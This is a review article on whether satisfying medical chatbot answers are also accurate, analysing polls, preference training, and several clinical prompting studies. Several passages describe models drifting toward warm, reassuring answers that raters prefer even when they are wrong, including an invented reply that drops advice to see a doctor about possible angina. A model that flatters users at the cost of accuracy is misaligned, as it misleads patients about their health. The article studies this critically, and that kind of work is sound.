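# User satisfaction and factual accuracy in medical answers from language models

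## What satisfaction and accuracy mean for a medical answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many people put medical questions to chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Researchers judge the answers by whether they satisfy the reader and whether they agree with medical evidence. An answer can do either without the other, and the worrying case is a wrong answer that readers like.

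### Who asks, and for what

Pollsters have counted patients better than any other group. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, a fifth to make sense of lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A wrong answer is especially harmful to that last group, because a patient who stays at home never sees the doctor who would have caught it. In an earlier KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year.

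Clinicians ask narrower questions, such as whether two drugs are safe together or what the trials found about a treatment. They can check some of the information they receive when they have time. Hospitals also use the models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a nurse or doctor edits and sends the drafts. The clinician who approves a draft may like it for different reasons than the patient who receives it.

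### Measuring satisfaction

A satisfaction rating is the score a user gives an answer or a consultation for how well it met their needs, usually on a 5-point or 100-point scale. Polls use coarser scales. Of the chatbot users Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed, 47% called the health information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful.

Perceived accuracy is how correct an answer seems to its reader, and users seem to distinguish it from satisfaction. Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information*, published in April 2026, asked users to rate chatbots on several qualities. Healthcare Dive reported that 18% rated them extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found them very convenient. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between 47% and 18% is only a rough guide, but many people evidently find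 a chatbot very helpful without thinking it very accurate. Neither number measures whether the answers were correct.

Rating scales also have a practical weakness because scores cluster near the top. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) analysed US Medicare survey data in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* and found average scores above 8.5 out of 10 on every item except time in the waiting room. If nearly everyone gives an 8 or a 9, a real difference between two kinds of care is hard to detect.

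In a pairwise preference test, a rater sees two answers to the same question and must pick the one they prefer. People often find comparing answers easier than scoring them, but the result is only relative, so the preferred answer may still be bad.

### Measuring accuracy

Factual accuracy is agreement with medical evidence or guidelines, and researchers establish it in two main ways.

Researchers can ask experts to grade each answer. The better studies blind the experts to whether a person or a model wrote it. Expert time is expensive, and experts disagree. Fluent prose can also sway them, as it can other readers.

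The alternative is to compare the answer with a reference answer fixed in advance, such as the correct dose or a diagnosis that a later test confirmed. This takes little work, and another team can repeat it exactly. It works well for questions with one defensible answer, but poorly for questions like "should I worry about this mole?" It can also miss omissions, since every sentence in a reply may be true even if the reply leaves out the instruction to go to hospital tonight. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria each worth points, are meant to catch such omissions.

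The most useful measure here is the error rate among answers that users found satisfying. If users rate 200 answers and find 150 satisfying, and experts then judge 15 of those 150 wrong, that rate is 10%. It can't be calculated from the average satisfaction and accuracy scores alone.

### Four different things called a trade-off

People who say that satisfaction trades off against accuracy may mean any of four things. The example answers below are invented.

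The first claim is that a change of style makes the model less accurate. Response style covers tone, length, structure, reading level and expressed confidence, but not medical content. Suppose a man of 58 writes that his chest feels tight when he climbs stairs. With its ordinary settings, the model answers that this may be angina and that he should see a doctor promptly. After a developer tells it to sound comforting, it answers, "That must be unsettling! Most people who feel this are just a little out of shape, so be kind to yourself and build up slowly." The second answer leaves out both the possible angina and the advice to see a doctor. To show this kind of effect, researchers need to ask the same model the same questions, change only the style, and measure accuracy in a way that does not depend on how pleasant the text is.

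User ratings can also miss errors that don't affect an answer's style. For example, a reply to a question about paracetamol might say, "Two 500 mg tablets every four hours is fine, up to twelve a day." The reply is short and clear, but the dose is dangerous because the usual adult limit is eight tablets a day. A reader who doesn't know the limit has no reason to mark it down. Evidence for this would come from users and experts scoring the same answers, some containing errors, and users rating the wrong answers about as highly as the right ones.

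Some users understand correct advice but dislike it. Suppose a model answers, "You have a cold, and antibiotics do nothing against the virus that causes it. Rest, drink fluids, and see a doctor if you are worse in a week." This advice is guideline-aligned, meaning that it matches the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend, but someone who wanted antibiotics may give it two stars out of five. A test of this effect would keep the style constant and vary the recommendation. It should also ask readers whether they think the advice is correct, to distinguish those who disbelieve it from those who believe it and resent it.

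Finally, a more accurate answer may take longer to reach or to read. Suppose a woman asks about a bad headache and the model replies, "Before I can advise you I need to ask nine things. Did the pain reach its worst within a minute?" The questions are good and the eventual advice is right, but she has closed the window by the fifth question. Researchers who want to detect this have to record time taken, word count and abandoned conversations alongside accuracy.

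The distinction matters because these problems need different remedies. If a comforting tone makes the content worse, a developer can remove it. If readers can't recognize a wrong dose, changing the tone won't help, and someone who knows the correct dose has to check the answer. Changing the unwanted advice about a cold to raise its satisfaction score would be a mistake. A slow answer may only need a faster model. Many studies report a simple correlation between satisfaction and accuracy, which could reflect several of these problems at once.

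### How developers change an answer

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, such as "Reply in plain language, in under 150 words", that a developer gives the model before the user's message. The instructions add text for the model to continue from but don't change the model itself, so their effect disappears when the developer deletes them. This makes system prompts convenient for experiments.

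In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on chosen examples, which changes its numerical weights. Training on a few thousand sympathetic replies will make the model's later replies sympathetic without any instruction. The change applies to every question, including questions unlike those in the examples, and it can have effects that nobody intended. Whether fine-tuning for warmth (wording that signals friendliness, empathy and good intent) lowers accuracy is disputed.

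Preference training uses raters' choices between answers instead of selected example answers. The model writes two answers to one prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. They then train the original model to produce answers that score well. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cautions against treating these picks as ground truth, because raters work under time pressure and ambiguity and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

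### The Bradley–Terry model, and how tone wins

The usual way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so only the differences between scores matter. Developers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the observed picks most probable.

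Now suppose raters compare answers that are either warm or plain, and either correct or wrong. They choose the warm answer over the plain one 80% of the time. They cannot see the error, so between two answers of the same tone they pick the correct one 50% of the time. Inverting the formula gives a score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for warmth and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 for correctness. The last column of the table shows the results if raters are slightly better informed and pick the correct answer 60% of the time, which raises the score for correctness to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. For simplicity, the example assumes that the two scores add.

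| Answer | Score, error invisible | Score, error sometimes visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm and correct | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| Warm and wrong | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Plain and correct | 0 | 0.41 |
| Plain and wrong | 0 | 0 |

When raters can't see the error, they prefer the warm wrong answer to the plain correct one 80% of the time. Better raters still prefer it 73% of the time. For the plain correct answer to win most of the time, raters would have to spot the error more reliably than they respond to warmth, which here means picking the correct answer more than 80% of the time.

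When raters cannot see errors, training on their ratings puts no direct pressure on accuracy. Whether accuracy falls depends on whether the style they like tends to come with mistakes. Suppose that before training, half of a model's answers are warm and half are plain, and that 20% of the warm ones and 10% of the plain ones are wrong. If training raises the share of warm answers to 80%, the overall error rate rises from 15% to 18%. If warm and plain answers had been wrong equally often, the same shift would not have changed the error rate.

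Machine-learning researchers know these limits well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes among them a bias towards long answers and the use of a single number for every quality, and suggests scoring helpfulness, safety and accuracy separately. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) says the method suits only qualities that matter everywhere and that a rater can observe on the surface, such as style, politeness and detail. By that standard, the method is unsuited to judging whether a drug dose is correct.

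Public rankings in which visitors vote between two chatbots use the same formula. On the scale that *RSI Arena* (2026) uses, a lead of 100 points means an expected 64% of the votes. Voters prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so the ranking corrects for length and for the number of headings, list items and bold phrases. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), on a French voting site, applies a similar correction and warns against treating the corrected scores as a measure of skill alone. The correction is incomplete for medical answers because it removes credit for headings but not for a soothing tone, and no adjustment for style can reveal an error that the voters missed.

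### A precedent from ordinary medicine

Health plans scored doctors on patient satisfaction, and sometimes based their pay on it, well before people rated chatbots. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known warning about this practice. It used data on 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor, drawn from a national US survey that follows each household for two years. In the first year, respondents reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. None of the five questions measured whether the doctor was right. The researchers divided respondents into quarters by satisfaction and compared their later outcomes, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health, smoking and earlier use of care.

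The most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care in the second year than the least satisfied quarter, and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. Their odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher, and their odds of an emergency visit were 8% lower, though the latter difference was borderline. Among the 36,428 people with mortality data, followed for 3.9 years on average, 1,396 died. The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). The two middle quarters did not differ clearly from the least satisfied quarter.

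Fenton and colleagues' suggested explanation is that patients ask for tests and drugs they do not need, doctors agree to please them, and the extra care does harm. In the terms used above, these patients are users who dislike correct advice, and their doctors give in to them.

The study was observational, so illness could explain the link between satisfaction and death. Seriously ill people may get more attention from doctors, rate them more highly for it and die sooner, even if pleasing patients does no harm. In the letter *Satisfied to Death*, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) asked whether the result was spurious and gave several methodological reasons why it might be. Fenton and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. The satisfied patients in their study reported better health than the others, and when the team excluded roughly the sickest 16%, judged by self-rated health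 and number of chronic diseases, the excess risk of death rose to 44%.

In a later study with more data, *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), some of the same researchers followed 92,952 adults for two years each. They found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for social and demographic factors. When they also adjusted for health status, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying, but the link held only in women. They took this as evidence against the idea that hidden illness explained the first result. Another possible explanation is that some people answer every survey question generously, about their health as well as their doctor. Adjusting for reported health would then compare them with people who really are healthier, so a link between satisfaction and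 death would appear only after the adjustment.

Two other analyses address the mechanism more directly, and both count against it. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalyzed the 2000–2005 survey data, separating deaths that medical care can prevent from deaths that it cannot. Satisfaction was linked to the deaths that care could not have prevented, but not significantly to those it could have, which would be odd if poor care were the cause. More than half of the respondents had also moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, which makes a single rating an unreliable basis for predicting deaths years later.

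Sanghavi and colleagues tested whether patients are more satisfied when clinicians' patients receive more low-value care. For 100,743 primary care clinicians, they measured how much of this care patients received, counting eight services such as early back scans for ordinary back pain. They took satisfaction scores from a separate sample of patients with very little overlap, so that one patient's temperament could not affect both measures. They compared ten groups of clinicians, ordered by how much low-value care their patients received. Average scores differed by no more than 0.058 points out of 10, except for waiting times. Patients of clinicians whose panels received the most low-value care were no more satisfied, and they reported more late appointments.

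Other studies found the opposite of Fenton's result. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Tsai and colleagues calculated that Medicare paid $2,698 less per major operation at hospitals that patients rated more highly. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites Boulding and colleagues' finding that satisfied inpatients were less likely to return to the hospital within 30 days. In *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties*, counties with worse-rated facilities had higher death rates, though comparing whole counties is weak evidence about any one patient.

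*Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), the newest and most cautious review, covers 30 studies, all of them in hospitals or other specialist care. Seven showed a consistent link between better experience and better safety, six showed none and 17 were mixed. No study found that worse experience went with better safety. King and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because none of the studies was a randomised trial, and they called for experiments. Experiments are hard to run on a doctor's manner but much easier on a chatbot's, because a researcher can rewrite one line of the system prompt and ask the same questions again.

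## A dry-eye triage prompt that raised accuracy and slowed the answers

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing accuracy and user satisfaction*, ran a similar experiment, though they changed much more than one line. They wrote a prompt to help a chatbot judge how soon someone with dry eyes should see a doctor, and compared its answers with and without the prompt. They concluded that the prompt raised accuracy but somewhat lowered user satisfaction. But the paper contains two incompatible sets of figures, and in one of them satisfaction went up.

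### How the experiment worked

The researchers produced the complaints themselves rather than taking them from patients. They based them on the Ocular Surface Disease Index, a 12-item questionnaire for grading dry eye disease, and produced 5,747 in English and 5,747 in Chinese. In February 2024 they sent the English complaints to OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Chinese ones to ERNIE Bot 4.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Some requests failed because of a rate limit, leaving 5,624 English answers and 5,745 Chinese ones. The researchers did not report results separately for each model, so the prompt may have helped one much more than the other.

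The prompt was a sequence of nine messages. In the first, the researchers told the model to act as a dry-eye specialist, look for triggers and recommend treatments, from conventional drugs to herbal remedies, taking into account the patient's age, lifestyle and medical history. In the next four, they asked for possible causes, the most likely cause, the type of eye condition and the most probable diagnosis. In the next three, they asked whether the condition could get worse, whether it could clear up by itself and when the patient must see an eye doctor. In the last, they repeated the complaint and asked, "How soon should I seek medical attention?"

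The team had thousands of free-text answers to score, so they had to reduce each one to "urgent" or "non-urgent". Three researchers labelled a fifth of the data by hand and settled disagreements by vote. The team then used those labels to train BERT, an older and much smaller language model that is good at sorting text into categories. The accuracy figure for the chatbots depends on this classifier's labels, which the team reports were 98% accurate.

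Finally, five recruits used the chatbots and gave two satisfaction ratings from 1 to 100. They rated "service experience" by whether the answers were prompt, comprehensible and engaging, and "medical quality" by whether they were professional, beneficial and relevant to the recruits' concerns. The medical quality rating is closer to perceived accuracy than to factual accuracy. Overall satisfaction is the average of the two ratings.

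### Two sets of figures

Wang and colleagues report different results in the body of the paper and in the abstract. The abstract has no overall satisfaction score, so the last two entries in the bottom row are averages of its two ratings, calculated in the same way.

| Measure | Body, no prompt | Body, prompt | Abstract, no prompt | Abstract, prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on urgency | 74.1% | 94.6% | 80.1% | 99.6% |
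| Time per request | 0.84 s | 7.81 s | not given | not given |
| Service experience | 95.5 | 64.0 | 95.5 | 84.7 |
| Medical quality | 65.1 | 91.7 | 73.4 | 96.7 |
| Overall satisfaction | 80.3 | 77.85 | 84.45 | 90.7 |

Overall satisfaction fell by 2.45 points according to the figures in the body of the paper, but rose by 6.25 points according to those in the abstract. The authors still conclude in the abstract that accuracy trades off against satisfaction.

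The second set was already in the abstract posted on the journal's site when the paper was provisionally accepted, so it wasn't introduced during typesetting. The supplement is unlikely to explain it. Wang and colleagues say the five supplementary tables contain the simulated complaints, the models' answers with and without the prompt, and one sample case. Someone could perhaps recompute the accuracy from those answers, but not the satisfaction scores.

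The body's figures look more trustworthy than the abstract's. They recur in the table, the results and the discussion, and the averages work out exactly. The abstract's 99.6% is also hard to reconcile with a classifier that mislabels 2% of answers. With only two labels, mislabelling an answer reverses whether it appears right or wrong. For the measured error to be 0.4%, most of the classifier's mistakes would have had to fall on answers that the chatbot had also got wrong. (The classifier may have done much better on prompted answers than on the others, but Wang and colleagues don't report this.) They also make smaller errors, giving the number of complaints as 2,075,747 in the conclusion and at one point calling the classifier DETR, the name of a model that finds objects in images.

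### Whether the triage got better

The rise in accuracy from 74.1% to 94.6% would be valuable if the answer key was sound. The methods section defines a complaint as urgent, meaning that the patient should see a doctor within a week, if the symptoms occurred occasionally or never. It defines a complaint as non-urgent if one or more symptoms were present at least half the time. These definitions look reversed. The authors may only have swapped two phrases while writing, but if the labels in the answer key were also swapped, the prompt made the models more likely to label infrequent symptoms urgent and frequent ones non-urgent.

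The definition may also make the second group much larger than the first. One frequent symptom is enough to put a complaint in the second group, and a complaint that covers several symptoms will often include a frequent one. If that group held 90% of the complaints, a model that gave every patient the advice meant for that group would score 90% without sorting anyone. Wang and colleagues don't report the size of the groups or how often the models missed an urgent case, which is the most dangerous error in triage.

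Even with a sound key, it would be unclear which part of the prompt helped. The nine messages combine a specialist role, a reminder about the patient's background, a chain of diagnostic questions and a direct question about timing, which is exactly what the researchers scored. They describe the comparison only as a query without a prompt. If that query did not ask about timing, much of the gain may come from adding the timing question. Sending the complaint with only that question, the ninth message, would have shown how much the other eight added.

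Elaborate reasoning prompts may not add much. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* (Berghea, Berghea and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Jeon and Kim of four "chain-of-thought" methods, which get a model to reason in steps before it answers. Across five models, Jeon and Kim found no significant difference between the methods, and they concluded that the choice of model and dataset mattered more. But all four methods asked for reasoning, so this is weak evidence about how any of them compares with a plain question.

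Wang and colleagues did at least include a baseline without a prompt. Berghea and colleagues cite a count by Zaghir and colleagues in which 61% of the medical prompting studies reported no such baseline. Without one, nobody can tell whether a prompt improved on the model's ordinary answer.

### Why the service score fell

A prompted request took 7.81 seconds and a plain one took 0.84. If the longer time covers all nine messages in the prompted sequence, each message averaged 0.87 seconds, about the same as a plain request. The delay would then come from sending the messages one after another, and the accuracy gain might not require that delay.

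Wang and colleagues blame the delay for the fall in the service score from 95.5 to 64.0. It is a likely cause, since they asked the raters whether the answers came promptly. But the same question covered clarity and engagement, and the prompted condition produced a series of replies instead of one. They also note that some text was repetitive and that sifting through it could frustrate users. They could have separated the delay from these other possible causes by showing one group of raters the prompted answers immediately and another the same answers after eight seconds.

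There were also only five raters, so a single rater could have caused the 2.45-point fall in overall satisfaction by scoring 12.25 points lower while the other four changed nothing. The 31.5-point fall in the service score is harder to dismiss, because no single rater could have caused it on a 100-point scale. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the raters differed.

The overall result depends on how the two ratings are combined, too. If medical quality has a weight of *w* and service experience has the rest, the change in overall satisfaction on the body's figures is

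$$26.6w - 31.5(1-w) = 58.1w - 31.5$$

With equal weights, this gives the reported loss of 2.45 points, but the loss becomes a gain once *w* exceeds 0.54. On these figures, people who care slightly more about the advice than about the service would be more satisfied with the prompted answers.

The study provides weak evidence that making answers more accurate can slow them down, and that users mind the delay. It provides no evidence that users disliked correct advice, since the medical quality rating rose by 26.6 points. But that rise does not show that the raters could recognize accurate advice, because they might have rated longer answers in a specialist's voice just as highly even if those answers misjudged the urgency.

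If delay is the main problem, engineers could reduce it with the methods Wang and colleagues suggest: simpler prompts, parallel processing, stored answers to common questions, and a hybrid system that uses the long prompt only for some queries. A developer could also hide the intermediate steps and display only the final advice, which would remove the repetition but not the wait.

### Telling the model that it is a doctor

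The dry-eye prompt began by giving the model a role, a popular technique called role-play or persona prompting. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested this technique more directly, using models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Such models might suit a rural clinic without reliable internet, but they are far weaker than the models behind the main commercial chatbots.

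Hariprasad drew 200 questions with fixed answers from each of three sets. MedQA comes from the US medical licensing exam and MedMCQA from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA asks for a yes, no or maybe answer based on the abstract of a research paper. The models received each question in five versions: the original, a formal version, a simplified version, a role-play version that asked the model to answer as a physician, and a direct version with almost no framing.

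The best-known result concerns Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model, which got 48.0% of the MedQA questions right with the direct prompt and 26.5% with role-play, a drop of 21.5 points. The direct prompt was the model's best, so the drop from the original wording was smaller, at 18 points. The table gives the percentage correct with the original wording and then with role-play. It leaves out a fifth model, Meditron, which was not trained to follow instructions and often failed to give a readable answer.

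| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 Mini | 44.5 → 26.5 | 52.0 → 37.5 | 42.5 → 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 47.5 → 47.0 | 56.5 → 48.0 | 59.5 → 65.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 39.0 → 35.0 | 42.5 → 40.5 | 28.0 → 27.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5 → 34.0 | 44.5 → 41.5 | 39.5 → 34.5 |

Hariprasad concludes that role-play consistently reduced accuracy across all models and datasets. The table mostly supports this. Role-play scored lower in ten of the twelve comparisons, but it was Llama 3.2's best style on PubMedQA. Several of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance, since a gap of 2 points on 200 questions is only four questions.

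The large fall for Phi-3 Mini may not reflect any loss of medical accuracy. Hariprasad cut off every reply after 10 tokens (a token is often a word or part of one) and used a program to find the chosen letter, counting the answer as wrong if the program found none. For Phi-3 Mini on MedQA, 10.5% of replies had no readable answer, or about 105 of the 1,000 replies across the five styles. The 18-point fall amounts to only 36 questions. In the abbreviated prompts that Hariprasad prints, the role-play version ends with "Your answer (A, B, C, or D)", while the other four ask for the letter alone. The role-play wording could lead the model to write a longer reply that is cut off before the letter. Hariprasad notes that this model's failures seem to depend on prompt style, but doesn't report how many came from role-play.

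The formal version complicates the explanation further because it also gives the model a role, beginning "You are a medical expert". Phi-3 Mini scored 44.5% on MedQA with it, the same as with the original wording, so a role by itself didn't lower the score there. Something else in the role-play wording did, whether the reference to sitting an exam or the looser instruction about format.

Gemma 2 was the most consistent model across the five wordings, but on 77 of the 200 MedQA questions it gave the same wrong answer every time. A user who rephrases a question and gets the same answer may take that as confirmation, but with this model the answer would often be wrong.

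Ordinary differences in wording can matter even when no one is experimenting with roles. *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* tested seven models on instructions that doctors had written for a range of clinical tasks, and every model's performance varied substantially with the wording. So a hospital that tests a tool with one doctor's instruction can't assume that a colleague's will work as well.

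Salmi, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *A proof-of-concept study for patient use of open notes*, tested a persona on a task closer to what patients do. They gave three models from 2024 (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5) a real note that a neuro-oncologist had written after a patient's visit, with questions about it that people with brain tumours had helped to write. In some runs they added "You are an expert oncologist who specializes in brain cancer," and they also varied the order of the questions. The doctor and the patient then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including accuracy and tone, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them.

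ChatGPT-4o with the persona scored highest. It and three other combinations averaged between 4 and 5 on nearly every criterion. Claude reached that level with or without the persona when the questions were in their standard order, while Gemini did so only without the persona. The persona therefore seems to have helped ChatGPT-4o, made little difference to Claude and perhaps hurt Gemini. Salmi and colleagues found a significant interaction between model and prompt, which fits this reading.

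Their other statistics are harder to interpret. They conclude that the persona significantly improved every model's ability to give an empathetic and actionable response. But in one part of the results they report significant differences in tone, use of evidence and consistency, and in another they report no significant differences on any criterion. The study also used only one note and two raters, both of whom were co-authors.

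The doctor and the patient who rated the answers gave similar scores for accuracy, but on empathy and tone they agreed no more than chance would predict, and the patient tended to give lower scores. With only one doctor and one patient, this may be a difference between two individuals, but it is still a reason to be wary of studies in which doctors judge how an answer will feel to a patient.

### Changing the wording and keeping the medicine

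Developers often ask models for plain language, but a model may then simplify the medicine along with the sentences. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, tested a prompt meant to prevent this. It told the model to keep the medical content the same for every user and adapt only the wording. It also asked for a direct answer, an explanation of the medical background, the limits of what is safe, signs that call for professional care, and concrete next steps. It prohibited stock disclaimers and empty reassurance.

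They started with 60 low-risk health questions, such as one about the age limits for the HPV vaccine. Because models may also respond to the phrasing of a question, they expanded these into 4,320 versions in English and Chinese. Five models answered every version with and without the prompt. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then scored how much useful information each answer had lost, from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

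| Model | Information loss, no prompt | Information loss, prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.323 | 2.139 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.245 | 2.117 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.947 | 2.883 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.295 | 2.268 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.159 | 2.213 |

The prompt reduced the loss by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen. It did little for GPT-5.4 and made DeepSeek slightly worse, although DeepSeek's next steps became a little more concrete. Xu and colleagues compared DeepSeek's answers pair by pair and found more loss in 892 cases, less in 683 and no change in the other 2,745. The same instruction can evidently help one model and harm another, so a developer has to test it again after switching models.

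Two medically trained annotators checked 230 answers and found omissions but no factual errors. The automated scores seem reasonably reliable, as they matched the human scores exactly for 82% of these answers and never differed by more than one point. A more serious problem is that the prompt asked for much of what the scoring rewarded, including medical mechanisms, safety limits and next steps. Some of the improvement may come from those requests and not from the instruction to hold the content fixed. Xu and colleagues didn't ask users to rate the answers, so the effect on satisfaction is unknown.

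A rewritten leaflet is easier to check because it can be compared with the original. US medical organizations recommend that patient leaflets be readable at a sixth-grade level (roughly age 11 or 12), but many are much harder. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies in which language models simplified such material. The models, most consistently GPT-4, generally made the text easier by the usual readability formulas, but they often missed the target grade. Results for content were mixed, and the rewritten versions could contain inaccuracies even when they scored as highly similar to the originals.

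The formulas themselves help to explain how this can happen. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which most of the studies used, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The invented instruction "Take one tablet each morning, unless your doctor has told you that your kidneys are weak" has 16 words and 21 syllables, which gives it a grade of 6.1. Cutting it to "Take one tablet each morning" lowers the grade to 2.9, an apparent improvement of more than three school years, but removes the warning. A developer who adjusts a prompt until the grade looks right could reward this kind of cut.

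Krenn and colleagues recommend that an expert check every simplified leaflet before patients see it. An expert can restore a missing warning, but may be a poor judge of whether the text is clear to someone without medical training. In all 31 studies, only experts assessed whether lay readers would understand the result.

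## How lay readers rate accurate and inaccurate medical answers

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed members of the public medical answers that physicians had graded. They concluded that people find inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as a doctor's. Readers rated the accurate answers only slightly higher than the inaccurate ones. The fluent style of the answers may have hidden their errors, but the study did not test this. The full statistics are in the 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*.

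### How the physicians graded the answers

The researchers took 150 questions, split equally among six areas such as medications and diagnostic tests, from HealthTap, a site where registered doctors answer the public's medical questions. GPT-3, a long-outdated OpenAI model, wrote one answer to each. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, then judged whether all the information in each answer was accurate. A "Yes" earned 3 points, a "Maybe" 2 and a "No" 1, so an answer's total could range from 4 to 12. Answers scoring 10 or more (56%) counted as high accuracy, and the rest (44%) as low accuracy.

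An answer could be rated low accuracy without any physician calling it wrong. The grading form defined "Maybe" as information that is debatable or depends heavily on the situation, and an answer with three Maybes and one Yes scores 9, which counts as low accuracy. An answer with three Yeses and a No scores 10, which counts as high accuracy even though one physician called it wrong. Shekar and colleagues write that no high-accuracy answer received a No, but this doesn't follow from the points. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may only have been vague, and accepting one of those was not a serious mistake for a lay reader.

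The physicians also knew that a model had written every answer, which seems to have lowered their marks. In a follow-up, three of the four also graded the HealthTap doctors' answers, again knowing the source. Six other physicians graded both kinds of answer blind. The table shows the average accuracy score from three graders, out of 9.

| Graders | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
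| Knew the source | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Did not know the source | 8.24 | 8.11 |

The blinded physicians found no significant difference between the doctors' answers and the AI's. They gave the doctors' answers nearly the same marks as the unblinded physicians did, so general leniency does not explain the result. Blinded graders would therefore probably have put fewer of GPT-3's answers in the low-accuracy group. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge the unblinded physicians' bias, but their experiments on lay readers rely on those physicians' grades.

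### What the readers made of them

The researchers chose 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers. They recruited about 100 people online for each of three experiments, and each person read ten randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs. In the main rating experiment, 96 people judged the answers without knowing who had written them. Validity was a yes-or-no question, and the other ratings are averages on a 5-point scale.

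| Rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Shekar and colleagues mainly compare the AI's answers with the doctors' answers. Readers found the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more satisfying, trustworthy and valid than the doctors'. The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on all three measures, but the differences were not significant.

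The doctors' answers were a weak standard for comparison, however. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors contribute to such forums voluntarily and were probably trying to be useful rather than as thorough as possible. Some of the answers printed in the study contain typing errors, and one repeats the patient's question in full before advising a visit to a family doctor or neurologist. People who rate a model's answer as highly as these answers may still rate it well below what a doctor would say in a consultation.

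The raters were also not the patients who had asked the questions. They had to imagine asking their own doctor, so they had no symptoms to check the answer against and risked nothing by accepting it. Readers' stated intention to seek care did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer, and Shekar and colleagues did not establish whether the care would have been unnecessary. They nevertheless warn in their abstract that readers of low-accuracy answers would seek unnecessary medical attention.

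### Whether readers could tell accurate from inaccurate

Comparing the two groups of AI answers with each other better shows whether readers noticed errors. The high-accuracy answers did better on every row of the table. In the supplement, the researchers report p-values for these gaps of 0.12 for validity, 0.16 for trust and 0.18 for satisfaction. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if accuracy made no difference, and all three are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

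That is weak evidence that readers saw no difference. The p-values include a correction for three comparisons, and without it the p-value for validity would be about 0.06. Each group also had only 30 answers. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, the true gap in satisfaction could be anywhere from slightly below zero to a little over half a point.

The third experiment suggests that the gap is real. In it, 100 new people rated answers from the same pool after seeing a label with each answer's supposed author. Whichever label they saw, they gave the high-accuracy AI answers higher average scores for satisfaction, trust and validity. The gap in satisfaction ranged from 0.23 to 0.62 points.

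Accuracy may not explain why readers were more satisfied with the accurate answers. GPT-3 wrote only one answer per question, so the accurate and inaccurate answers were about different questions. GPT-3 may have done better on easy questions, and readers may be more satisfied with answers to those questions whether or not the answers are right.

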